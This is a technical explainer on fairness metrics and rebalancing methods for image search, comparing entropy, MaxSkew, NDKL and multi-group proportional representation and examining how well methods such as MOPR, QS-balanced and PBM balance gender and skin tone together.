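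### The score of an average page

These figures describe each method's average row, whereas most studies score every page and then average the scores. The two approaches can give very different results. The earlier pages A and B, whose imbalances cancel out, each have an entropy of 0.5 and a MaxSkew of 0.69, but their average has an entropy of 1 and a MaxSkew of 0.

For entropy, KL divergence and the gaps, the average row always looks at least as balanced as the pages do on average. For MaxSkew, it can look more or less balanced than they do, because MaxSkew uses a logarithm. For example, if one page shows a single subgroup and another is perfectly even, their MaxSkew scores are 1.39 and 0, which average 0.69, but the average of the two pages scores 0.92.

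Google's 0.75 is therefore an upper limit on the typical entropy of its pages. The standard deviations between pages allow a rough estimate of the true figure, since entropy falls by about

$$\frac{1}{2\ln m}\sum_g \frac{\text{SD}_g^2}{\bar{p}_g}$$

That puts the average page at about 0.60 for Google and 0.77 for QS-balanced. The difference between them is about twice the difference between the averages, because Google's results vary more by occupation.

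### Counting the top positions more

None of the scores so far depends on the order of the top *k* results, so a page with all its darker-skinned women in the last row scores the same as one with them spread throughout. *k* also has to suit the display, because the first 50 images can score well even if the 10 that fit on a phone do not.

The usual rank-weighted score is normalised discounted KL divergence, or NDKL, which Geyik and colleagues adapted from earlier work on ranking. It takes the first result, then the first two, then the first three, and so on, and calculates the KL divergence of each of these shorter lists from the reference. The final score is a weighted average:

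$$\text{NDKL} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\text{KL}_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad Z = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

The weight is 1 for the first result alone, 0.29 for the first ten and 0.18 for the first fifty. Early images affect the score even more than these weights show, because every longer list also includes them.

For twelve results with three people from each of the four subgroups, NDKL depends on the order. It is 0.40 if the subgroups alternate one person at a time, and 0.82 if the results show three lighter-skinned men, then three lighter-skinned women, then three darker-skinned men, then three darker-skinned women. MaxSkew is 0 and entropy is 1 for both orders.

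The lower figure shows why NDKL is hard to interpret. Zero should mean perfect balance, but a list of one person can't be balanced, and the lowest possible score for twelve results and four equal subgroups is 0.40. The minimum depends on list length and the number of subgroups, so a score of 0.4 could be ideal in one study and poor in another.

*Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023) adds that advantages and disadvantages at different ranks do not compensate for each other. KL divergence is never negative, so a stretch with too many people from a subgroup can't cancel an earlier stretch with too few. Later results can still improve the score as long as they bring the cumulative mix closer to the reference. Like entropy, NDKL doesn't show which group is disadvantaged. With two groups and an even reference, swapping every man for a woman and every woman for a man leaves the score unchanged.

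Researchers have tried other ways to take rank into account. *FAIR* (2021) replaces each KL divergence with its reciprocal, to reward lists that are fair near the top instead of penalising unfair ones. *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (2021) applies skew and NDKL to combinations of attributes, and adds a ratio that compares the lowest and highest average attention among the subgroups. The ratio uses attention because people may not look at every result and pay more attention to those near the top.

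*They're All Doctors* (2024) uses NDKL, MaxSkew and MinSkew for image retrieval, with equal shares as the reference. But NDKL's discount was designed for a single column, so it is only a guess at how people scan a grid of pictures. Click data are a better source of weights where they exist, as in Gleason and colleagues' audit.

### Twelve groups in twelve places

In *SocialCounterfactuals*, Howard, Madasu and colleagues used MaxSkew to test six image-text models on combinations of race and gender. Photographs of some combinations are scarce, so they generated pictures with Stable Diffusion, in sets of twelve. A set might show the same construction worker once for each combination of six races and two genders, with as little else changed as possible. After filtering, they had 7,936 sets covering a wide range of occupations. They searched these images with neutral phrases such as "a construction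 worker" and scored the top 12 results.

The pool for each occupation is evenly split by design, so a shortage of pictures can't be mistaken for a model's preference. However, the small number of results creates a different problem. With 12 groups and 12 places, an equal share is one image, so MaxSkew is the logarithm of the largest group's count. CLIP's average of 1.02 corresponds to a largest group of about 2.8 images.

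Twelve images drawn at random from an even pool would also have an average MaxSkew of about 1.0, because some group nearly always gets two, three or four places by luck. The score of 1.02 is therefore much less alarming than it looks on its own. This comparison doesn't prove that CLIP is neutral, though. The pictures in a set are near copies, so a model unaffected by race and gender might return a whole set together and score close to zero.

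Howard and colleagues then trained three of the models further on their generated pictures and tested them on occupations left out of the training:

| Model | Average MaxSkew before | Average MaxSkew after |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.02 | 0.77 |
| ALIP | 1.40 | 1.16 |
| FLAVA | 0.98 | 0.79 |

For CLIP, the size of the largest group fell from about 2.8 images to about 2.2. Results also improved for unfamiliar jobs, though the test pictures came from the same generator.

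For "doctor", CLIP returned slightly more women than men, but none of the women were Black. This clearly illustrates why it helps to look at combinations, since gender balance can hide a missing group. It is weak evidence of a pattern, though, because a random draw of 12 images from a pool with equal numbers from each group would miss any given group about 35% of the time.

The paper also reports that CLIP's MaxSkew is much lower on two collections of real photographs, at 0.27 and 0.32, and concludes that its own dataset reveals more skew. Those tests covered single attributes, which have fewer groups. Against equal shares, MaxSkew can't exceed ln *m*, which is 0.69 for two groups and 2.48 for twelve, so part of the difference comes from the higher maximum with more groups. Entropy has a fixed range, but having more groups than places is still a problem.

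### FairRAG's three scores

Shrestha, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *FairRAG*, retrieve photographs of people to guide an image generator towards more varied output. They score both the retrieved and generated images with normalised entropy, averaged over 80 prompts about professions and other roles. The paper's entropy formula is missing a summation sign in the denominator, but the text gives the maximum score as 1, which matches the formula used here.

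The retrieved sets score 0.902 for gender, 0.526 for skin tone and 0.478 for the intersection. The intersection includes age, so 0.478 does not measure the balance of gender and skin tone alone. Six age bands, two genders and the ten Monk tones make 120 groups, and each set has only 20 images. Even if all 20 people belonged to different groups, the score would be ln 20 / ln 120, or 0.63. Random draws from a perfectly even population would average about 0.60. The 0.478 is therefore fairly close to the practical limit, and comparing it with the 0.902 for gender makes little sense.

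The more informative comparison is with ordinary retrieval from the same database:

| Retrieved sets | Gender | Skin tone | Age, gender and skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 0.622 | 0.558 | 0.447 |
| FairRAG | 0.902 | 0.526 | 0.478 |

The intersectional score rose even though the skin-tone score fell. Gender balance improved from the equivalent of an 85–15 split to about 68–32, and age balance improved too. The higher intersectional score therefore doesn't show that darker-skinned women appear more often, and the published figures can't settle whether they do. Software assigned all the labels and based skin tone on the average colour of facial pixels, so lighting could have affected the skin-tone scores.

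### What recent papers mean by "intersectional"

Lian and colleagues report one of the few recent retrieval scores for gender and skin tone jointly. They searched COCO 2017, a collection of captioned photographs, and measured MaxSkew in the top 1,000 results. CLIP scored 0.134, and their method for removing bias from its embeddings lowered that to 0.101. This means the most over-represented subgroup went from about 14% above its reference share to about 11%.

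Their reference is the mix in the candidate pool, not equal shares, so results that reproduce the pool would get a perfect score, however few darker-skinned women it contains. A list of 1,000 is also far longer than what a user looks at, and a model's bias tends to be weaker over a long list than in the first few rows. Their classification experiments offer no evidence about skin tone because they use CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, with gender and age as the two attributes.

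In *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, An, Jang and colleagues (2026) look for parts of a model's internal representation that respond to gender, age or race, and switch them off. Targeting all three attributes at once reduced gender skew by 11.4%, age skew by 19.5% and race skew by 12.0%. These figures come from a table titled "Intersectional Fairness (MaxSkew) Results", where "intersectional" refers to targeting the attributes together. Skew is still measured separately for each attribute, so all three scores can fall while a combination such as older Black women becomes scarcer. The test images are labelled for race but not skin tone.

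*Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) also takes its age, gender and race labels from FairFace. Datasets that label gender along with age or race are easier to find than ones that label skin tone, and this largely determines which combinations researchers test. A reader who sees "intersectional MaxSkew" should check which attributes the groups combine, and whether the score counts those combinations at all.

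### Precision by subgroup

Some retrieval scores are broken down by subgroup but don't measure which groups appear in the results. Goyal and colleagues search with photographs instead of text, using about 3,000 faces from Casual Conversations to find the most similar faces among some 24,000 in UTKFace. Their score, Precision@K, is the share of the *K* closest matches that have the same gender label as the person in the query. They average it separately for each gender, skin-tone and age group of the people in the queries.

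If precision were 95% for lighter-skinned men and 75% for darker-skinned women, the model would be worse at matching the gender of darker-skinned women. Like the error rates in *Gender Shades*, this gap measures how well the system works for each group. It doesn't measure the skin tone of the people retrieved, which UTKFace doesn't record, so a search that returned only lighter-skinned women for every photograph of a darker-skinned woman would have perfect precision.

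Higher precision can mean less balance. When every match has the same gender as the query, precision is 100% and the gender entropy of the results is zero. That may suit someone looking for similar faces but not someone who typed "doctor".

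## Multi-group proportional representation: a worst-case measure

A page with no darker-skinned women can still get a fairly good MaxSkew or entropy score. Oesterling and colleagues proposed multi-group proportional representation (MPR), which checks many possible imbalances and is the size of the largest one, along with a retrieval method that keeps it low. How much MPR shows about the joint mix depends on which imbalances it checks, and one version in their main experiment did not check the joint mix at all.

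### The largest gap

MPR starts with a family of statistics. Each statistic is a rule that gives every image a number, such as +1 for a woman and −1 for a man. For each statistic, take the average over the results, subtract the average expected under the reference distribution, and ignore the sign. MPR is the largest of these gaps:

$$\text{MPR} = \max_{c \in C} \left| \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} c(x_i) - E_Q[c(X)] \right|$$

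Here *C* is the family, *c* is one statistic in it, *x<sub>1</sub>* to *x<sub>k</sub>* are the retrieved images, and *E<sub>Q</sub>* is the average under the reference distribution *Q*.

The earlier page of 25 lighter-skinned women and 25 darker-skinned men shows why the family matters. The reference here is 25% for each subgroup:

| Statistic | Lighter-skinned woman | Darker-skinned man | Average on the page | Expected | Gap |
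|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (+1 woman, −1 man) | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Skin tone (+1 darker, −1 lighter) | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gender × skin tone | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

If the family contains only the first two statistics, MPR is 0 and the page looks perfect. Adding the third raises MPR to 1, the maximum for this family and reference.

Decision trees are a convenient way to include combinations. A tree asks a few yes-or-no questions about an image ("Is this a woman?", "Is this person darker-skinned?") and gives a number that depends on the answers. Its depth is the number of questions it can ask in a row. Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, worked out the worst case for trees that answer +1 or −1. When a tree can separate all the subgroups, the largest gap comes from giving +1 to every over-represented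 subgroup and −1 to every under-represented one. MPR is then

$$\sum_g |p_g - d_g|$$

where *p<sub>g</sub>* is a subgroup's share of the results and *d<sub>g</sub>* its reference share. Half of this sum is the share of places that would have to go to someone from a different subgroup to match the reference.

Celis and Keswani's averages for Google and QS-balanced give quite different pictures depending on the family:

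| Family of statistics | Google | QS-balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical or anti-stereotypical gender | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Lighter or darker skin | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Every +1/−1 rule for the four subgroups | 0.70 | 0.66 |

QS-balanced is a large improvement over Google on gender alone, but it is hardly better on the full family, because the largest gap is now the shortage of darker-skinned people, which QS-balanced barely changed. It showed more improvement on entropy and MaxSkew because it evened out the lighter-skinned subgroups. When only the worst gap is reported, real progress on a smaller problem may not affect the score.

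The statistic with the largest gap also identifies the groups involved. Jung and colleagues used this to examine pictures from image generators. For the prompt word "terrorist", SDXL scored 0.47 with decision trees that split on one attribute and 0.79 with trees that split on three, which were whether the person was male, Indian or Middle Eastern. The higher score doesn't prove that the combination is the problem, because a deeper tree can also add up several separate imbalances.

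### Images that stand in for the reference

The reference is easy to write down for four subgroups with equal targets. With many attributes, or statistics based on embeddings, the expected averages aren't known in advance, so Oesterling and colleagues estimate them from a curated dataset, a collection of images meant to have the desired mix of people. They often use FairFace, a set of face photographs designed to be balanced by race, gender and age. They warn that any bias in the curated dataset carries over into the results, and recommend that the people affected help design it.

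They also let the reference depend on the query. For "a photo of a programmer", they use the 10,000 closest matches from FairFace as the reference. This can make the reference more relevant, but the same embedding model ranks both collections, so if it associates programmers with men, the reference may contain too many men as well.

As with skew and KL divergence, the score depends on the reference. Jung and colleagues generated pictures of programmers of ENIAC, an early computer whose six programmers were women. One model had an MPR of 0.40 against an even gender split and 0.69 against the top 100 Google images for the same prompt. A method that evened out gender scored 0.03 and 0.32 against the same references. They describe the Google images as showing only women, but some must have shown men, because an all-women reference would have raised the scores by more than 0.29.

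A richer family needs more reference images because MPR reports the largest gap, including gaps caused by chance. For example, take a perfectly even page and a curated dataset of 1,000 people drawn at random from a perfectly even population. With +1/−1 statistics, the average MPR from chance alone is about

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{G-1}{m}}$$

where *G* is the number of groups and *m* the number of reference images. That comes to 0.03 for two genders, 0.08 for ten subgroups and 0.28 for 120. With enough groups, a perfect page can look seriously unbalanced.

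Oesterling and colleagues give a more general guideline. To estimate MPR to within ε for *M* queries, with probability 1 − δ, their proof asks for

$$m \ge \frac{32\,\text{VC}(C)}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

VC(*C*) is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family is. It is the largest number of cases for which the family can produce every possible pattern of +1s and −1s. For rules that treat every group separately, it equals the number of groups. With ε = 0.1, ten queries and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 6,700 images for two genders, 32,300 for ten subgroups and 384,000 for 120. Ten times as many queries would add only about 115 images to each figure.

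Judging by the chance errors, these totals are far higher than necessary, and Oesterling and colleagues call the bound conservative. The proof also drops a logarithm from the first term. The formula is therefore better for comparing families than for deciding how many photographs to collect.

Jung and colleagues tested the same trade-off by experiment. They treated the MPR of 5,000 generated pictures of CEOs as the true value, then estimated it 30 times from smaller sets. The largest error shrank as the sets grew and was bigger for deeper trees. An auditor can count everyone on a page of 50 search results, so in that comparison this kind of error comes only from the reference.

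### How MOPR chooses images

MOPR, short for multi-group optimized proportional retrieval, looks for the images most similar to the query whose MPR stays below a chosen limit, ρ. Oesterling and colleagues set it out as a loop:

1. Give each image in the pool a weight between 0 and 1, so that the weights add up to *k* and the total similarity is as high as possible. At first there are no other constraints, so this selects the ordinary top *k*.
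2. Find the statistic with the largest gap between the weighted images and the curated dataset.
3. If the gap is at most ρ, or the loop has reached its maximum number of rounds, return the *k* images with the largest weights.
4. Otherwise, require that statistic's gap to be at most ρ, keep all the earlier requirements, and go back to step 1.

Suppose a search first returns mostly lighter-skinned men. The worst statistic might be gender in the first round and skin tone in the second. Once those two constraints are added, both totals match, but the page might still have no darker-skinned women. The next round detects that gap only if the family includes combinations of gender and skin tone; otherwise, the loop stops.

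Ordinary regression can carry out step 2 without checking every statistic in the family, which may contain infinitely many. Each retrieved image gets the value 1/*k*, each reference image −1/*m*, and every other image in the pool 0, and the regression fits a model that predicts these values from the labels. If the labels help to predict them, the results and the reference have different mixes, and the fitted model, once rescaled, is the statistic with the largest gap.

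The rescaling keeps MPR between 0 and 1, but it makes the raw scores hard to interpret because most values are tiny. With 10,000 images in both the pool and the curated dataset, a page of 50 images, all of men, would score only about 0.05 on gender against an even reference. Oesterling and colleagues' graphs avoid this problem by showing MPR as a fraction of the score for plain retrieval.

The weights in step 1 can be fractions, which makes the calculation much faster than choosing whole images. *Multi-attribute Group Fairness In k-nn Queries On Vector Databases* reports that count limits on several attributes at once make exact nearest-neighbour search computationally hard. MOPR finds an approximate solution instead. Its weights are usually close to 0 or 1, so rounding them does little harm, but Oesterling and colleagues note that MOPR can miss the best solution when ρ is very small. MOPR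 took about 1.6 seconds to choose 50 images with up to ten rounds, while MMR, which adds images one by one for similarity and variety, took 267 seconds.

### The UTKFace results

The most informative results come from the UTKFace test. Oesterling and colleagues retrieved 50 face photographs, labelled by gender, race and age, for each of ten occupations: programmer, nurse, architect, scientist, artist, chef, lawyer, teacher, engineer and doctor. The target was an equal share for each group. With two genders and five race categories, that meant five images (10%) per subgroup. For each method, they used the setting with the lowest average MPR.

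They ran MOPR with linear statistics, which add up a number for each label, and again with decision trees of depth 3. The third method here, DebiasCLIP, adds learned tokens to the text query to make the person's gender harder to predict. The figures are average percentages of the results:

| Method | | White | Black | Asian | Indian | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | Men | 21.2 | 13.2 | 10.8 | 21.2 | 1.4 | 67.8 |
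| | Women | 17.2 | 6.6 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 32.2 |
| | Total | 38.4 | 19.8 | 14.8 | 24.0 | 3.0 | |
| MOPR, linear | Men | 7.8 | 10.2 | 13.0 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 50.0 |
| | Women | 12.2 | 9.8 | 7.0 | 8.2 | 12.8 | 50.0 |
| | Total | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | |
| MOPR, trees | Men | 11.0 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 10.2 | 8.8 | 50.4 |
| | Women | 10.6 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 10.2 | 9.6 | 49.6 |
| | Total | 21.6 | 20.0 | 19.6 | 20.4 | 18.4 | |
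| DebiasCLIP | Men | 20.4 | 8.2 | 5.4 | 11.0 | 3.8 | 48.8 |
| | Women | 19.4 | 9.4 | 8.4 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 51.2 |
| | Total | 39.8 | 17.6 | 13.8 | 21.0 | 7.8 | |

(The paper prints the Asian total for the tree version as 18.6, but 10.0 and 9.6 add up to 19.6.)

Linear MOPR matched the gender and race totals exactly for all ten queries (the standard deviations are zero), but the subgroups ranged from 7.0% for Asian women to 13.0% for Asian men. With trees, the range narrowed to between 8.8% and 11.0%, but the totals were no longer exact.

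### Why exact totals came with uneven subgroups

A linear statistic gives each image a number for gender plus a number for race. Call them α<sub>g</sub> and β<sub>r</sub>, and let *P(g, r)* be the share of the page with gender *g* and race *r*. The average over the page is

$$\sum_{g,r} P(g,r)\,(\alpha_g + \beta_r) = \sum_g P(g)\,\alpha_g + \sum_r P(r)\,\beta_r$$

The right-hand side contains only the share of each gender, *P(g)*, and the share of each race, *P(r)*. If these shares match the reference, the gap is zero for every α and β, whatever the joint shares are.

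For example, a page could show ten White women, ten Black women, five Asian women, five Asian men, ten Indian men and ten men from the "Others" category. It has 25 women, 25 men and ten people of each race, so its linear MPR is zero even though four of the ten subgroups are missing.

With two genders and five races, the gender and race totals leave four joint quantities undetermined. Linear MOPR sets them by choosing the images most similar to the query that still meet the totals. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) describes a similar case in citizens' assemblies, where the quotas cover single features and the joint mix depends on the selection algorithm.

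A tree can split on gender and then on race, so it can single out Asian women or any other subgroup. If every tree of depth 3 had a gap of exactly zero, all ten subgroups would be at 10% and the totals would be exact too. The small errors in the tree version therefore come from how MOPR searched, not from what trees can measure. The limit ρ may have allowed them, or the final rounding may have introduced them. The fitting procedure also builds a tree one split at a time, so it can miss the tree with the largest gap. Age may also have contributed, because the target was balanced on every labelled attribute and 50 images can't cover every combination of gender, race and age.

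In an appendix, Oesterling and colleagues write that the linear version can "perfectly balance across intersectional groups". That is true of the gender and race totals but not of their intersections. The main text also presents these linear results as exactly achieving equal representation. Yet the researchers warn that balance on separate attributes doesn't guarantee balance across combinations. They criticise Lang and Skowron's earlier work on choosing committees for targeting each attribute's total separately, but MOPR does the same when it uses linear statistics on separate gender and race labels.

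The averages also make individual pages look more even than they were. Combining the error in each average with the spread between queries, as for the Google results earlier, shows how far a typical subgroup was from 10% on a typical page:

| Method | Typical distance from 10% |
|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 13.2 points |
| DebiasCLIP | 7.2 points |
| MOPR, linear | 3.8 points |
| MOPR, trees | 1.2 points |

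One image is two percentage points, so linear MOPR was typically off by about two images in a subgroup that should have had five, while the tree version was off by less than one. Trees are the better choice for someone who wants joint balance. Their worst total, White people at 21.6%, is less than one image too high.

Replacing the two gender labels and five race labels with ten joint labels, such as "Asian woman", would fix the linear version. A linear statistic could then give each subgroup its own value, so the statistic's average would depend on each subgroup's share of the images. Linear functions of embeddings may also capture combinations, because an embedding can represent "Asian woman" as something other than the sum of "Asian" and "woman".

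With only ten non-overlapping subgroups, an even simpler method is to take the five best matches from each. This gives exactly 10% per subgroup, with the highest similarity possible for that mix, provided the pool has enough images. MOPR is more useful when there are many overlapping groups, but those cases also need the most reference images.

### Balancing gender alone

DebiasCLIP has a different problem from linear MOPR. Its gender split is nearly even, at 48.8% to 51.2%, and so is the split within most races. But White people make up 39.8% of its results and "Others" only 7.8%. Even linear statistics would detect this imbalance, because the race totals are wrong.

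Jung and colleagues found much the same in image generators. They used MPR to compare methods for balancing generated pictures of people in several occupations. FairDiffusion, a method that targets gender, cut the average gender score from 1.18 to 0.27. When the score also covered age and race, it fell only from 1.89 to 1.32. A model they trained to reduce MPR reached 0.08 for gender and 0.25 for all three attributes. FairDiffusion's higher score on all three shows that balancing gender left a lot of imbalance elsewhere. It doesn't show how much of that imbalance was in combinations of attributes, because uneven race or age totals alone would raise the score.

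None of these MPR experiments measured skin tone. UTKFace's images are labeled by race, so adding up the table's columns does not give a count of darker-skinned women. For some of their other image collections, Oesterling and colleagues used software to predict race. The percentages in the UTKFace table don't apply to skin tone, but the algebra does, since a linear statistic would not capture the joint mix of gender and skin tone either.

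### What the balance costs in similarity

In the UTKFace test, the images chosen by linear MOPR were on average 0.90 times as similar to the query as those from plain retrieval, with a standard deviation of 0.07 across queries. Oesterling and colleagues report lower figures for DebiasCLIP (0.85), MMR (0.80) and a method that removes gender-related features from the embeddings (0.78). PBM, which balances predicted gender, kept more similarity (0.94) but left the race totals almost unchanged. The 0.90 figure applies only to linear statistics, not to the trees that produced more even subgroups.

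It also doesn't mean that 90% of the images were relevant. CLIP's similarity scores for text and photographs tend to fall in a narrow range, so even a poor match can get much of the score that a good one gets. UTKFace has no occupation labels, and many of its faces give no clue to the person's job. Oesterling and colleagues ran a better test of relevance on photographs labelled by occupation, counting how many results showed the right job. They describe MOPR's precision as competitive with the other methods.

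They also caution against relying on the averages over ten queries, because each query draws on a different set of images and another method may do better than MOPR on a particular query. The comparison also favours MOPR because they chose each method's settings by MPR, the score that MOPR is built to reduce, and because three of the four rival methods were designed or trained to deal with gender, not race.

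## Methods that choose a more balanced set of images

MOPR needs a curated dataset, and it controls the joint mix of gender and skin tone only if its statistics can capture combinations of the two. The other methods mostly balance one attribute at a time. A few aim to balance both together, but indirectly, so their effect on a subgroup such as darker-skinned women has to be measured by counting the results.

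### A control set instead of labels

Celis and Keswani designed QS-balanced for image collections in which nobody has recorded gender or skin tone. It runs on top of an existing search engine. The person running it supplies a control set, which is a small group of photographs of visibly different people, and the algorithm looks for images that match both the query and one of those photographs. For a query *q*, a candidate image *I* and a control photograph *F*, the score is

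$$(1-\alpha)\,A(q, I) + \alpha\, d(I, F)$$

*A* is the image's distance from the query and *d* is its distance from the control photograph, so lower scores are better. The setting α determines how much the control set affects the score, and the main experiments set it to 0.5. The algorithm takes the best-scoring image for each control photograph, then the next best for each, and continues until the page is full, skipping any image it has already used.

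Both distances are computed with VGG-16, a neural network trained to recognise objects. It turns each picture into a list of numbers, and *d* is one minus the cosine similarity of two pictures' lists. For the occupation images, *A* is the average distance from ten reference pictures of people in the job. Celis and Keswani put both distances on a common scale before adding them.

Suppose a page has two places, the query is "CEO", and the control set has one photograph of a lighter-skinned man and one of a darker-skinned woman. The pool contains five images, with these invented distances:

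| Image | From query | From control man | From control woman | Score for control man | Score for control woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: lighter-skinned man in a suit | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | **0.15** | 0.45 |
| B: lighter-skinned man in a suit | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| C: lighter-skinned woman in a suit | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| D: darker-skinned woman in a suit | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.65 | **0.30** |
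| E: darker-skinned woman in a laboratory | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Ordinary search would return A and B, while QS-balanced returns A and D. If α were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the control woman's best match would be E, who looks like a scientist, because the query would have little weight. If D were not in the pool, the best match at α = 0.5 would be C, who is lighter-skinned. Choosing the same number of images for each control photograph therefore doesn't guarantee equal numbers from each subgroup.

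A control set can in principle target the joint mix of gender and skin tone, since each photograph shows a person with both. The set used for the main results had 24 portraits of parliamentarians from *Gender Shades*. Celis and Keswani drew them at random, requiring equal numbers of men and women and equal numbers of each skin type. This fixes the totals for gender and skin type but leaves their combinations to chance. If gender and skin tone were independent in the draw, a set with 12 women and 12 darker-skinned people would include between four and eight darker-skinned women about 96% of the time, and exactly six only about a third of the time.

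The researchers also tried three other control sets, two of them hand-picked from Google results, and reported the one that performed best on gender and skin tone together. So the published figures are probably a little better than a new user should expect.

### MMR-balanced and the redundancy term

MMR-balanced adds a penalty for repetition. It builds the page one image at a time, and at each step adds the image with the lowest value of

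$$(1-\alpha-\beta)\,A(q,I) \;-\; \beta \min_{J \in R} d(I,J) \;+\; \alpha \min_{F \in T} d(I,F)$$

*R* is the set of images already on the page and *T* is the control set. The middle term favors images that are far from those already chosen. Celis and Keswani set α and β to 0.33, which gives the query, the redundancy term and the control set equal weight. The algorithm compares candidates with the images on the page at every step, so it is slower than QS-balanced by a factor that grows with the length of the page.

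The paper describes the last term as a deterrent to choosing several images that match the same control photograph. The term can't do this on its own, because its value for an image doesn't change as the page fills. It rewards an image for resembling *any* control photograph. Only the redundancy term favors images that differ from each other, and it compares their general appearance. A page could therefore score well with many images that all resemble one lighter-skinned man in the control set, if their poses and backgrounds differed. QS-balanced at least gives each control photograph the same number of places on the page.

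Removing the control set leaves MMR (maximal marginal relevance), a standard way to avoid near-duplicates in search results. DET, the other method in the comparison that seeks variety, first narrows the pool to the images that best match the query, keeping about three for every place on the page. It then looks for the set of these images whose lists of numbers have the largest determinant. For two images with lists of equal length, the determinant is largest when the lists point in unrelated directions and zero when they are identical.

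### What happened on the occupation images

The figures here are averages over 96 occupations for pages of 50 images. "Query score alone" means QS-balanced with α = 0, and "control set alone" means QS-balanced with α = 1.

| Method | Anti-stereotypical gender | Darker-skinned | Both | Similarity to query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| Query score alone | 0.35 | 0.13 | not reported | 0.47 |
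| QS-balanced | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| MMR-balanced | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| MMR | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| DET | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Control set alone | 0.48 | 0.15 | not reported | 0.30 |

QS-balanced and MMR-balanced raise the anti-stereotypical share by half compared with Google but barely change the share of darker-skinned people. Google is an imperfect baseline, however, because its ranking also uses text from web pages. Compared with the query score alone, which uses the same image distances, the control set raised the darker-skinned share from 0.13 to 0.17. Most of that increase was needed just to match Google's share.

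The share of people who are both darker-skinned and anti-stereotypical in gender rises mainly because the anti-stereotypical share does. In every row that reports this joint share except MMR's, it is close to the product of the two separate shares. (For MMR it is 0.05, and the product is 0.03.) For QS-balanced, the product is 0.45 × 0.17 = 0.077, and the reported joint share is 0.08. If the darker-skinned share had stayed at Google's 0.16, the product would still have been 0.072. Products of averages are a rough guide, and coding by stereotype can conceal a shortage of women, but there is no evidence in these figures that QS-balanced or MMR-balanced raised the joint share beyond what the separate shares would produce.

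Similarity fell from 0.48 for Google to 0.38 for QS-balanced, a loss that Celis and Keswani describe as not very large. It is more than half of the loss for the method in the last row, which ignores the query, returns the same 50 pictures for every job, and scores 0.30. Some of QS-balanced's loss may be harmless, because the reference pictures for each job came from Google's top results. If most of them showed lighter-skinned men, a good picture of a darker-skinned woman in the same job could score lower for looking different.

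### Why varied pictures can show similar people

MMR had the lowest share of darker-skinned people in the comparison, even though variety is its whole purpose. (The paper gives the figure as 0.09 in one table, while the subgroup shares in another add up to 0.12. Both are below the 0.13 for the query score alone.)

This happens because VGG-16 was trained to tell objects apart, so the features it produces reflect backgrounds, clothing, camera angles and cropping as well as the person. Suppose a page already shows a lighter-skinned man at a desk. Another lighter-skinned man, wearing a hard hat on a building site, is very different from the first by this measure. A darker-skinned woman at a similar desk may be much closer, so the redundancy term favours the man on the building site.

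Celis and Keswani also scored how varied each method's pages were overall, and the ranking was almost the opposite of the one for gender. DET's pages were the most varied, while QS-balanced and MMR-balanced, which had the most anti-stereotypical images, produced the least varied pages. This may be because pictures that resemble parliamentary portraits also resemble each other.

### The supply limit

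These methods can only choose from the images already in the collection. Celis and Keswani repeated the test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with facial attributes as queries. For "smiling", the 50 best matches were all women, and QS-balanced raised the share of men to about a third. For "mustache", it changed nothing, because everyone in the collection with a mustache was a man.

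They give the same reason for the small number of darker-skinned people in their occupation results. When they increased the share of darker-skinned women in the control set, the share in the results also rose, but it seemed to go no higher than the share in the whole dataset. That limit is low, since by the exact counts darker-skinned women appear in 318 of the 9,600 images (3.3%) and make up 5.8% of the people with both labels.

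On average, only about three of an occupation's 100 images are labelled as showing a darker-skinned woman, while an equal share of a 50-image page would be 12 or 13. But QS-balanced can also take images from other occupations, and the full pool has 318 images with this label, enough to fill a 50-image page more than six times. Random selection from this pool would give about 3.3% darker-skinned women, whereas a method that can recognise them can choose a larger share.

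So the ceiling probably reflects the distance measure as much as the pool, because the measure evidently responds little to gender or skin tone. This was clearest when images were chosen from the whole collection by their similarity to the control set alone, with no query. About 15% of the people in the chosen images were darker-skinned, compared with 17% of people in the pool who had a skin-tone label, and roughly 30% were women, compared with 42% in the pool. If the control set was the same as in the main results, half of its photographs showed women and about half showed darker-skinned people.

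More pictures of darker-skinned women would still help, especially pictures of them in the relevant jobs. A similarity measure based on faces instead of whole scenes might also help, but it would move the method closer to inferring the labels it was designed to work without.

### PBM and its pairs

Kong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Test-Time Bias for Fair Image Retrieval*, tried the opposite approach on the same occupation images. Their method, post-hoc bias mitigation (PBM), guesses each person's group and then selects by group:

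1. Software sorts the pool into men, women, and images in which gender is unclear or irrelevant.
2. The algorithm finds the best match for the query in each pile.
3. If the man and the woman have a higher average score than the best image from the third pile, both go on the page. Otherwise, the image from the third pile does.
4. The steps repeat until the page is full.

For example, if the highest-scoring image of a man scores 0.30, the highest-scoring image of a woman 0.26, and the highest-scoring image where gender is unclear 0.27, the method selects the man and woman together because their average, 0.28, is higher than 0.27. The same procedure works for skin tone, with images grouped into lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people.

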